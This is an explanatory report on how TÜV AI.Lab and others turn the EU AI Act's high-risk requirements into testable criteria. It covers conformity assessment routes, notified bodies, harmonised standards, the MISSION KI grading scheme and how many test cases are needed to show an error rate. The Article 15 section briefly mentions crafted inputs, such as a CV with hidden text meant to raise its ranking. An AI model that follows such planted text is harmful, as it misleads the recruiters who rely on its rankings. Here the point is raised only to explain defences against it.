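# TÜV AI.Lab's testing criteria and conformity assessment methods for high-risk AI

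## TÜV AI.Lab and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems

TÜV AI.Lab is a Berlin company that develops criteria and test methods for AI systems. The German inspection companies TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen founded it as a joint venture in October 2023. The European Union was then still negotiating its AI Act, which now governs AI systems sold or used in the EU. Much of the lab's work concerns the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which fall under its strictest product rules because of how they are used or because they are part of a regulated product.

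TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association. TÜV SÜD began in 1866 as an association for inspecting steam boilers and now employs around 30,000 people in about 50 countries. Most Germans know the TÜV companies from the regular roadworthiness test for cars, but the companies also inspect lifts, machinery, medical devices and many other products. They are independent in the sense that they do not make what they inspect, although the manufacturer or owner usually pays for the inspection.

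Inspectors can check a boiler or a brake by comparing a measurement with a limit, but for software that ranks job applicants, it is much less obvious what to measure or what the limit should be. The owners founded the lab to close this gap, with the stated purpose of translating the legal requirements for AI into practice. TÜV SÜD describes the lab's task as developing "quantifiable conformity criteria and suitable testing methods for AI". The lab also helps write technical standards. For example, it contributes to operational requirements and compliance standards in EUSAiR, an EU project on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments for AI), according to the project's partner profile *TÜV AI.Lab GmbH*.

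It is unclear from published descriptions of the lab whether it issues certificates itself. The EUSAiR profile mentions criteria, test methods and standards work, and a company profile on the website Populer adds that the lab supports the TÜV companies, but neither lists certification among its tasks. Among the lab's owners, TÜV NORD offers AI testing and certification, and TÜV SÜD certifies companies against ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Judging by these services, the lab probably develops methods while its owners test and certify. The joint certification programme due to enter regular operation in 2027 is consistent with this, since *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, a press release from the companies' trade association, TÜV-Verband, presents it as a programme of the TÜV organisations.

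### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is based on existing product law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

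The other route depends on the system's use. Annex III lists sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, credit, law enforcement and biometric identification. Software that sorts CVs for recruiters belongs here, even though no product safety law covers it. A provider (the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name) can avoid this classification by showing that its system poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. The exception does not apply to systems that profile individuals, as CV sorters normally do.

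In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed what the product route covers. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The regulation also removed machinery from the main product list. The Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Older explanations of the Act are out of date on this point. For example, slides that the lab's chief executive and a colleague presented at DIN, the German standards institute, in September 2024 show machines alongside medical devices and toys as typical cases.

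### What Articles 9 to 15 require

Seven articles of the Act contain the requirements for the high-risk system itself. The CV sorter is a useful example for all of them.

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in normal use and foreseeable misuse. The provider must then reduce those risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and must keep doing this for as long as the system is in use. One risk with a CV sorter is that it ranks women lower because past recruiters did.

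If a provider trains a system on data, Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also look for biases and correct them. That can require sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnic origin, which data protection law normally restricts. The European Union has moved the permission to use such data into a new Article 4a, with conditions that include deleting the data once the provider has corrected the bias.

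Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market. The documentation must contain enough information for an authority or outside assessor to judge whether the system complies. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. The 2026 amendments extended this option to somewhat larger companies, called "small mid-caps".

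Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that someone can later trace a malfunction or an emerging risk. Article 13, on transparency, mainly concerns the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The recruiter who buys the CV sorter must receive instructions that explain what it can and cannot do, how accurate it is and how to interpret its rankings.

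Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. A recruiter should be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard a ranking and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Because of this bias, recruiters may not overrule a ranking even when the system lets them.

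Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness means the system copes with errors, faults and unexpected inputs. Cybersecurity includes protection against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with the training data or crafting inputs that make a model fail. A simple example of a crafted input is a CV in which the applicant has hidden text to raise its ranking.

An assessor cannot test these duties as they stand. Article 15(1), which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It sets no metric, so accuracy could mean how often the CV sorter agrees with experienced recruiters, or how many qualified applicants it wrongly rejects. The same system may do well on one measure and badly on the other. The article also sets no threshold, so even if everyone agreed to count wrongful rejections, the assessor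 would not know whether 2 per cent or 10 per cent was still appropriate.

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and Article 15 requires them to state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. But providers choose these metrics and thresholds themselves. Two companies with similar CV-sorting systems could pick different metrics, meet their own targets and both declare their systems appropriate.

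An assessable criterion would be much narrower. It might require that the CV sorter wrongly reject no more than 5 per cent of qualified applicants in a test set of a given size and composition, and that the rates for women and men differ by no more than two percentage points. Those numbers are invented, and justifying real ones is the hard part. The legislators had good reason to leave such figures out of the Act, because the same article applies to exam scoring, credit checks and surgical robots, and no single figure would suit all of them. Others must supply the detail, and the lab is one of several organisations trying to do so.

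### Conformity assessment and the bodies behind it

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets the requirements that apply to it. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, uses a general definition from an international standard that also covers processes, organisations and people. The report notes that the outcome can be negative. For a high-risk AI system, the assessment comes before the system goes on the market. If it succeeds, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Depending on the system, the provider either does the assessment itself, which the AI Act calls internal control, or must involve a notified body.

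A notified body is an independent assessor that a member state has designated for this legal task and reported to the European Commission. Each designation covers only certain kinds of system, which are identified by a list of codes the European Union introduced in 2026. One set of codes covers the product laws, another covers biometric systems and a third covers the underlying technology. To assess AI that analyses images inside a medical device, a body needs the code for medical devices and the one for image and video systems. It needs both because experience with medical devices does not by itself make an assessor competent to judge a neural network. Agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, falls under a code for emerging technologies.

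Accreditation is a separate step in which a national accreditation body (in Germany the Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle) confirms that an assessor is competent to do a particular kind of assessment. The CEN-CENELEC report identifies ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for organisations that certify products, as the preferred basis for outside assessment of high-risk AI. An accredited company becomes a notified body only once the member state designates it.

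In a June 2026 position paper, the TÜV-Verband called accreditation a precondition for the work of notified bodies and argued that if too few bodies are accredited in time, companies could be unable to bring products to market when new rules take effect. The association has a direct interest because it represents companies that need accreditation to sell their services. The Act is somewhat more flexible than the paper suggests, because Article 29 allows an applicant without an accreditation certificate to prove its competence with other documents.

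Harmonised standards are meant to supply much of the technical detail that the Act leaves out. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, write them at the European Commission's request in a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits its reference for publication in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities and assessors presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may take another route, but they then have to show that their solution satisfies the Act.

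### When the duties apply, and which standards exist

As of December 2026, the high-risk requirements do not yet apply. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as the CV sorter, and to 2 August 2028 for AI under the product laws in Annex I, such as the surgical robot. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for regulated products, and many websites still give the 2026 date.

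The European Union justified the postponement by citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment structures. It also kept a generous rule for existing systems. A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Some systems in everyday use may therefore go without a conformity assessment under the Act for years after 2027.

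The standards have missed several deadlines. The Commission first requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. Slides published by the Council of the EU show that a second request, in 2025, moved the deadline to August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were then due to start. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that in October 2025 the two bodies decided to save time by skipping the final formal vote on a standard if the preceding consultation had a positive outcome, and dealing with any comments in the next version. It describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure.

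At least one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has now completed the process. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The standard is useful to providers but helps only indirectly with the problem of measurement. CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) covers how an organisation sets up, runs and improves the quality management system that Article 17 requires. A company with excellent procedures still has to decide, for example, how many qualified applicants its CV sorter may reject.

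The planned cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's draft *prEN 18282*, comes closer to what an assessor needs because it offers objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure adequately addresses a given vulnerability. It entered the consultation stage in May 2026, with publication forecast for January 2027, and the Commission would still have to review it after that. According to a fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, JTC 21 has published 18 standards documents and has 35 in development. The published ones include background reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, so the total is a poor guide to how much of Articles 9 to 15 a provider can already cover with harmonised standards.

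In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, pressed the Commission for more openness about how these standards are developed. This openness also matters for TÜV AI.Lab, which helps write AI standards while its owners sell assessments. The owners' technical experience is valuable in that work, but they stand to gain from standards that create demand for outside testing.

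## Who checks a high-risk system, the provider or a notified body

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who assesses a high-risk system before it goes on the market. This depends mostly on the system's legal category and only loosely on how much harm it could do. Three examples cover the main cases: the CV sorter, a camera system that compares the faces of people entering a football stadium with a list of banned fans, and an insulin pump with an AI component that sets the dose.

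### Three routes through Article 43

The CV sorter falls under point 4 of Annex III, on employment. For points 2 to 8, which cover every listed use except biometrics, Article 43(2) prescribes internal control, which requires no outside review before launch. Under Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 and examines its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation.

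Internal control applies even when no harmonised standards exist, so the provider of the CV sorter can judge the system against targets the provider sets. The provider may also pay for a voluntary certificate, but that does not replace the legal procedure.

The stadium cameras are a remote biometric identification system under point 1 of Annex III, assuming that data protection law allows the stadium to use them. Under Article 43(1), the provider can choose between internal control and a notified body only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing). If these do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, a notified body must assess the system under Annex VII. The quality management standard EN 18286 would not be enough on its own, so the stadium system will need a notified body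 unless standards for the other requirements are ready in time.

If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system, the provider cannot choose the assessor, because the responsible market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

The insulin pump is assessed under medical device law. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the procedures available under each product law. Its four authors work at the Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle, though the article does not necessarily reflect the organisation's official view. A pump that adjusts treatment from its own glucose readings is a class III device, the highest risk class. Its manufacturer can choose between two procedures, both of which involve a notified body. The body either assesses the manufacturer's quality management system and technical documentation,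 or examines a representative device and then verifies that the products conform to it.

The AI requirements become part of that assessment. In July 2026 the European Union rewrote Article 43(3), the paragraph on regulated products, and left the rest of Article 43 unchanged. The new version adds most of the Annex VII checks, including an assessment of the quality management system, to what the product law already requires. It also covers systems that fall into both categories. For example, an emotion recognition system that is also a medical device requiring outside assessment follows the medical device procedure.

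Some product laws, such as the one for toys, let manufacturers avoid outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. A toy maker whose product contains high-risk AI keeps this option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI. Until those exist, it will need a notified body.

### What a notified body examines

Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses the provider and its AI system. It begins with the quality management system, which includes the provider's procedures for design, testing, data management and monitoring after sale. For the stadium cameras, the assessor might ask who decides that a new version is accurate enough to release, and what happens when a steward reports a false match.

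The body then examines the technical documentation. Where relevant to its task, it must be given full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate. It can demand more evidence or further tests from the provider, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can also access the trained model and its parameters, but only after a reasoned request and once other reasonable checks have proved insufficient.

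A negative decision can be expensive, because a provider whose system fails over its training data has to retrain it before applying again. The notified body must explain what was wrong with the data. For example, if the stadium system misidentified dark-skinned visitors more often because the training set contained too few of them, the provider would have to retrain it and could not just improve the instruction manual.

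After approval, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system and may test the AI system again. Certificates last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. The body can renew them after a reassessment, or suspend or withdraw them if the system no longer complies. The CV sorter has no such certificate, so no expiry date triggers a reassessment.

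All three systems need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Extending the CV sorter to score video interviews would probably qualify. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider set out in advance in the technical documentation do not count. Where a notified body has issued a certificate, it decides whether a proposed change requires a new assessment.

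### What the AI Act Risk Navigator can tell a provider

A provider has to classify its system before it can apply these rules. TÜV AI.Lab developed a free online questionnaire, the AI Act Risk Navigator, to help with this. TÜV SÜD, which promoted the tool in September 2025, says it sorts AI systems and models into the Act's risk classes and shows companies which requirements apply.

To classify a system, the user has to answer the questions that determine its category under the Act. Is the use prohibited outright, as most live facial recognition by police in public places is? Does it appear in Annex III, and if so, does an exception apply? Is the AI part of a regulated product that requires outside assessment? The CV sorter is fairly easy to classify because it ranks and profiles job applicants. For the insulin pump, the result depends on whether the AI component affects safety. Setting the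 dose clearly does, while reminding the wearer to order supplies normally does not.

The result is reliable only if the answers are accurate. A developer who describes the dosing component as a convenience feature could get a reassuring result that no authority would accept. Classifications made before the July 2026 amendments may also be out of date.

Even a correct classification proves little about the system itself. The questionnaire would classify a CV sorter as high-risk whether it rejected every woman or treated applicants fairly. The class alone also doesn't determine who must do the assessment, since the CV sorter and the stadium cameras are both high-risk. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, describes its own online tool as giving an initial estimate of the risk level, and it is sensible to treat the Risk Navigator the same way.

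### How far the system of assessors has been built

Germany adopted its implementing law, the KI-MIG, almost a year after the EU deadline for naming the responsible authorities. The Bundestag passed it on 11 June 2026, and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, considered it on 10 July (Bundesrat, 2026). Committees had recommended that a mediation committee fundamentally revise the law, but that attempt failed (Pappelbaum, 2026, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*). The law took effect on 29 July.

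It makes the Bundesnetzagentur the main market surveillance authority, which checks systems once they are on the market or in use. The agency's responsibilities include certain AI systems used in worker management, critical infrastructure and education (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The agency also receives complaints and coordinates the other authorities. Existing product regulators remain responsible for their sectors, and the financial regulator BaFin supervises AI used by the firms it oversees.

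The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) has notified bodies designated by the authorities that already designate assessors under the product laws, not by the Bundesnetzagentur. For biometric systems, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) designates them for now, and the Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle evaluates the applicants. A designation takes effect only if neither the Commission nor another member state objects.

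The law also creates an independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur, made up of the agency's president and vice-presidents, to oversee biometric systems used in law enforcement. Under Article 43(1), this chamber would act as the notified body for a facial recognition system meant for the federal police. But most German police forces belong to the states, and the KI-MIG leaves supervision of state bodies to authorities chosen under state law. Sixteen states could therefore need people who can assess facial recognition.

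DEKRA, a German inspection company that competes with the TÜV companies, has publicly reported the most progress towards becoming a notified body. DEKRA (2026) announced on 10 March that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it for remote biometric systems, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. DEKRA called itself the first body accredited for biometric AI under the Act and said it was now authorised to carry out conformity assessments. But DEKRA mentions only an accreditation, and it also needs a notification before it can issue certificates under Annex VII.

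It is unclear whether any body has been notified under the Act yet. Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, warned in a comment on the political agreement behind the 2026 amendments that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices. Team-NB represents companies that want these designations, but its calculation is reasonable. Germany, at least, now has the national law that the procedures require.

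The amendments temporarily allow bodies already notified under a product law to assess the AI requirements too, provided an authority has checked their independence and relevant competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The recitals describe this power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, which would end about six months before the requirements for medical devices apply. The article gives only a deadline for applying, so it is unclear whether a body still waiting for a decision in February 2028 could continue to assess insulin pumps.

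### The dispute over self-assessment

The TÜV-Verband has pressed for more outside assessment since the Act was a draft. In a 2021 statement cited by Jacobs and colleagues, it warned that adding AI can make a product more dangerous, even one that never needed outside assessment before. The argument is simpler for Annex III systems such as the CV sorter, because the provider chooses the metric, runs the test and profits from a good result. An outside assessor can notice test data that favors the system, and a provider that expects an outside check may prepare more carefully.

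Outside assessors have their own incentives, since the provider pays them and can choose another assessor next time. Jacobs and colleagues note that academics often criticize this contractual relationship. Accreditation and supervision are supposed to keep these incentives in check.

The legislators had practical reasons for preferring self-assessment. Recital 125 of the Act explains that existing certifiers know product safety, but systems like the CV sorter pose different kinds of risk. It therefore limits outside assessment in the first phase, except for biometrics. Cost matters too, especially for small companies. *Das integrierte Konformitätsbewertungsverfahren der KI-VO am Beispiel eines KMU im medizinischen Sektor*, by Dieler and Wiens, examines the procedure before the 2026 amendments for a small developer of medical AI and calls the rules hard to get an overview of. Such a company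 also has to wait for an assessor, possibly for months, and may have to repeat part of the process after a major update.

The shortage of notified bodies is probably the best argument for self-assessment at the moment. If every Annex III system needed a notified body in December 2027, providers might have few to choose from. The TÜV-Verband uses the shortage to argue for faster accreditation, but it is also a reason not to send those bodies thousands more systems.

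Market surveillance is another argument for internal control, since authorities can demand the technical documentation and data sets, order a provider to fix or withdraw a system, and impose fines. But surveillance works best when somebody notices the problem. A patient whose pump delivers the wrong dose will usually find out, but a rejected applicant has little chance of discovering that the CV sorter ranked women lower, so the authority would have to look for the problem itself. The Bundesrat committee recommendations on the KI-MIG criticized the federal law for leaving much the larger part of this supervision to the states, which makes consistent checks less likely.

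Jacobs and colleagues are more concerned with regulated products, where outside assessment already exists. They object that the Act takes its risk classification and procedures from laws that mostly predate it. If a product law requires no outside assessment, an AI safety component in that product is not high-risk under Annex I, however much risk the AI adds.

The article's clearest example is a loophole for custom-made medical devices. Medical device law exempts most of these from outside assessment, even some in class III. Custom-made software that informs a diagnosis could therefore escape the high-risk requirements even if an error in it could cause a death. The article notes that the Act has no fall-back rule for such cases and calls for urgent correction. The criticism is persuasive because the exemption does not depend on whether the AI is safe.

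The second objection is that the original Article 43(3) let a notified body examine a product without assessing the provider's quality management system, if the product law did not require it. Jacobs and colleagues consider this inadequate for AI that keeps learning or whose decisions are difficult to explain, because a single inspection cannot show how the system will behave later. They want assessors to examine both the system and the organisation behind it, with continued surveillance during use.

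The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments would have added the quality management assessment but dropped the specific checks of technical documentation. The article, accepted in March and published in July, discusses this proposal rather than the final text. It warns that the change would reverse the problem, since some products could pass on their manufacturer's procedures alone. The final text includes both sets of checks and the follow-up audits, which addresses most of this objection.

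The gap in classification remains. The amendments may even increase the reliance on product law, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where equivalent protection under a product law allows AI requirements to be limited. The European Union responds that the Act complements the product laws by dealing with AI-specific risks such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. That is reasonable for the insulin pump, but does not help with a custom-made device that is never classified as high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues also advise manufacturers not to treat the CE marking as protection against product liability, since a product can pass the required procedure and still be unsafe.

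The rules for the CV sorter could change without full new legislation. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to bring systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III under all or part of the Annex VII procedure. It must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. There will be little evidence about internal control until the requirements have applied for a while, and notified bodies almost certainly don't have enough capacity now.

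## How legal requirements become criteria: the MISSION KI standard and the lab's white papers

A provider assessing its own CV sorter and a notified body examining stadium cameras both need criteria more precise than Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. TÜV AI.Lab does not appear to have published such criteria for high-risk systems, but it helped write the MISSION KI standard, a voluntary quality standard for systems below the high-risk class. The standard breaks broad values such as transparency down into things an assessor can check.

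### The lab's own publications

*Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a white paper the TÜV-Verband wrote jointly with the lab, is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Its summary calls for independent tests, more testing expertise and an internationally binding safety framework. These are policy demands and do not include a method an assessor could use to test a CV sorter.

The white paper *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) lists two co-authors from a "TÜV AI Lab", but it was published 17 months before the five TÜV companies founded the present lab. It is unclear how the two labs are connected, so the paper is weak evidence of the present lab's methods.

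The lab has been more open about why criteria are hard to write. In their slides for the DIN event, *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis*, Weindauer and von Janowski (2024) point out that nobody can calculate a failure probability for an AI model as engineers do for a mechanical part. Testers also have few statistics from earlier AI assessments, and many areas lack established test methods, metrics and benchmarks. Weindauer and von Janowski conclude that certifiers must monitor AI systems continuously and sometimes certify them again, because developers update the systems often and some keep learning in use.

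That was in September 2024, and the work was still going on in 2026. In *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will*, published in the weekly *Die Zeit*, Jürgens (2026) wrote that the TÜV still had to work out at the lab how to recognise trustworthy AI.

### The MISSION KI standard step by step

MISSION KI was a German federal initiative that ran from May 2023 to December 2025 under acatech, the national academy of science and engineering. According to *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), a press release from the German electrical engineering association VDE, five partners presented the quality standard in Berlin on 26 November 2025: VDE, TÜV AI.Lab, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, the consultancy PwC Germany and the AI Quality & Testing Hub. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* adds a sixth partner, CertifAI. It is not clear which parts of the standard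 TÜV AI.Lab contributed.

The standard is mainly for start-ups and smaller companies whose systems, such as a furniture shop's product recommendation system, fall below the high-risk threshold. The Act imposes at most transparency duties on most of these systems, so companies would use the standard to persuade customers, investors and public buyers. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the procedure in detail, although the OECD does not vet the entries.

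The shop first describes the use case, including the system's purpose, components and interfaces, and the setting in which it operates. It then carries out a protection needs analysis, working out what harm could follow if the system did not work as intended, and rates each need as high, moderate or low. A bad sofa recommendation does little harm, but purchase histories are personal data, so data protection would probably rate higher than human oversight.

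The shop can leave out some criteria if they meet defined conditions, but it must always assess reliability. The OECD entry gives the example of AI that optimises power distribution, where discrimination hardly matters but operators and regulators need to understand why the system made a decision.

In the quality assessment, the shop grades its system from A to D against a catalogue that covers data, non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight, reliability and AI-specific cybersecurity. It should support the grades with documents and technical tests, and an open-source tool guides it through the process. The final report compares the grades with the protection needs, and a high need requires an A.

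A company can do all this itself, and outside validation is optional. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) advertises help with every step, from preparing the protection needs analysis to documenting the result. This help is useful for a small company without AI specialists, but it is not independent validation, because the adviser has helped prepare the assessment.

The OECD entry is inconsistent about the pass mark. One passage requires every criterion to reach its target, while another applies the target to each of the six values as a whole. Under the second rule, for example, a strong grade for performance might make up for a weak fallback plan, because both are part of reliability.

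Passing means the company's measures look appropriate for the needs it identified. The standard does not quantify the remaining risk. The result covers only the version assessed. It lapses if the company changes the system's purpose or significantly modifies it, or if conditions change and the test no longer reflects real use.

### From a value to observable evidence

The MISSION KI catalogue draws on three earlier ones: Fraunhofer IAIS's AI assessment catalogue, a catalogue for AI cloud services from the security agency BSI, and VDE SPEC 90012. The last of these, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), sets out the structure of values, criteria, indicators and observables (VCIO) that MISSION KI uses.

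Transparency, for example, is a value. One of its criteria is the documentation of data sets, and an indicator for that criterion is whether the provider has documented where the data came from. The observables are the possible answers, graded from A to G. A provider gets an A for a structured datasheet that fully details who collected the data, how they did it and how the data were handled, and a G if it has documented nothing. MISSION KI has shortened the scale to four grades, so its wording may differ.

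VDE SPEC 90012 combines the grades by averaging them. An A counts as 0 and a G as 6, and the assessor rounds the average to a whole number. An A and a B average 0.5, which rounds up to 1, so the result is a B.

Averaging grades can hide a serious weakness. The criterion for robustness and reliability by design has eight indicators, one of which is whether the system copes with changed conditions and unusual inputs. A system that gets a G for this and an A for the other seven averages 0.75, which is still a B. The standard partly addresses this problem with "negative anchor indicators", where a G automatically fails the whole criterion, but this indicator is not one of them.

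Much of this approach could carry over to high-risk systems, especially linking each requirement to named evidence. A provider that has used MISSION KI would already have part of the documentation it needs. But passing the MISSION KI assessment gives no presumption of conformity and does not replace the procedures in Article 43. A high-risk provider also cannot drop human oversight just because its own analysis rates the need as low. Article 9 further requires it to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

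### Evidence for five requirements

VDE SPEC 90012 is a useful guide to what an assessor might request for the CV sorter. It appeared in April 2022, two years before the final Act, but was meant to be compatible with the draft.

The data governance criterion requires the provider to know where its data came from and to have checked that they suit the intended use. The assessor would request the datasheets and an analysis of whether there are enough data points, whether they match the setting, and where bias could arise. The analysis should also look for proxies, which are harmless-looking details that reveal something sensitive, as a career break in a CV can reveal motherhood. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data must also reflect the geographical and behavioural setting in which the system will operate, so American CVs alone would be a poor basis for a German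 product.

For most of this, the assessor checks documents, but they can also analyse the data directly, for example by counting the CVs from women over 50. If the provider used several data sets, under VDE SPEC 90012, the lowest grade among them counts. The BSI has published QUAIDAL, a more specialised catalogue for training data. According to heise online's *Data quality*, it turns requirements such as relevance and completeness into concrete modules.

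Assessing accuracy requires testing the running system. VDE SPEC 90012 requires the provider to document and justify its metrics and testing strategy. The top grade requires live testing in all the conditions the system is designed for, and in other situations the provider can reasonably foresee. Virtual testing within the design conditions receives a C.

None of these grades depends on the test result. A provider could choose its metrics carefully, run extensive live tests, find that the CV sorter rejects a third of qualified applicants, and still get an A for this indicator. VDE SPEC 90012 defines accuracy as the share of cases classified correctly, which can also be misleading. If only 5 per cent of applicants are qualified, a system that rejects everyone is 95 per cent accurate.

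The robustness criterion requires the system to keep working when conditions change or inputs are faulty. An assessor could give the CV sorter badly scanned pages, unusual layouts and foreign qualifications, then measure how much the rankings change. Documents are more useful for assessing the fallback plan. The assessor would check that they provide for an alert when the system fails, a log of what happened and a safe alternative, which may mean that recruiters read the CVs themselves.

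Transparency requires both kinds of check. The provider should show that it considered simpler models that are easier to understand, and explain why it chose its model. VDE SPEC 90012 gives its best grade for explainability to systems whose whole logic people can follow, and a lower one to those where only individual decisions can be explained. It also rewards providers that design the interface with feedback from users and the people affected. An assessor can read the records of that feedback or ask a few recruiters to explain why one applicant ranked above another.

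The evidence needed to show human oversight depends on the person's role. If a recruiter makes the final decision, the provider should define the expertise needed to judge a ranking. If a person must be able to take over from the system, the best grade requires testing the handover in every operating condition, and an untested handover gets a D.

The provider can also record the system's recommendation next to the recruiter's decision. An assessor could use these records to see how often the two differ. If they almost never differ, the rankings might be excellent, or the recruiters might not be checking them. A better test would be to insert some obviously wrong rankings and count how many the recruiters catch.

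Assessors can automate only part of this work. DKE's *SMART Standards für skalierbare KI-Prüfung* (2024), slides from a workshop with MISSION KI, outlines a system in which software reads a requirement from a standard, measures the AI system and compares the two. This works only if the requirement is unambiguous and measurable, and according to the slides, assessors will have to combine automated checks with ones that software cannot do. Automation is well suited to measuring error rates, but not to judging whether a recruiter understands a ranking.

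### How many test cases are enough

To illustrate what it takes to prove an error rate, suppose the CV sorter must keep wrongful rejections below 1 per cent of qualified applicants, and the assessor wants 95 per cent confidence that it does. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of these standards.

If the CV sorter's true error rate were 1 per cent, it would handle each qualified applicant correctly with a probability of 0.99. The probability of handling *n* independent applicants without a mistake would be 0.99 to the power of *n*, which first drops below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. A system with a higher error rate would be even less likely to get every case right. So if the CV sorter gets all 299 cases right, the assessor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 1 per cent.

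The test is strict because a single mistake means failure. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would pass only about 22 per cent of the time. The assessor could decide in advance to allow one mistake, but would then need 473 cases. Showing an error rate below 0.1 per cent would take 2,995 cases without a mistake. To show an error rate below 1 per cent for women and men separately, the assessor would need 299 such cases for each group.

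The calculation assumes that the 299 cases are a random sample of the qualified applicants the system will assess in its intended use. If they all applied to one engineering company, the result is weak evidence of how the system treats nurses. The cases must also be independent, so 299 copies of one CV with different names would not count. The provider must not have used them in training. Somebody also has to decide who was qualified, which is much harder than deciding whether a brake works. If the test uses past hiring decisions as the correct answers, those answers may reflect the recruiters' prejudices.

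Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. A system with an error rate of exactly 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a single test by luck. If the provider keeps testing with fresh samples and reports only the success, the chance of at least one pass exceeds 50 per cent after 14 attempts. The assessor therefore needs to know about every test, including the failed ones.

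This kind of testing is consistent with the lab's point about failure probabilities, because the result is an estimate for only one version of the system and one group of applicants. The estimate may no longer hold once the job market or the software changes.

### Two methods from outside the lab

TÜV AUSTRIA has published a catalogue whose method centres on statistical testing. Despite its name, TÜV AUSTRIA is not one of TÜV AI.Lab's owners, and the lab did not produce the catalogue. TÜV AUSTRIA has been developing it since 2019 with researchers in Linz and Hagenberg. The version presented in TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) covers secure software development, functional trustworthiness, and ethics and data protection.

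Functional trustworthiness is the part that resembles the 299-case example. The provider defines the application domain, meaning the range of cases the system is supposed to handle, and sets minimum performance requirements according to the risk. The assessor then tests the system on independent samples from that domain. For the CV sorter, "applications in German for nursing jobs at hospitals" would be narrow enough to sample, but "job applications" would be too broad.

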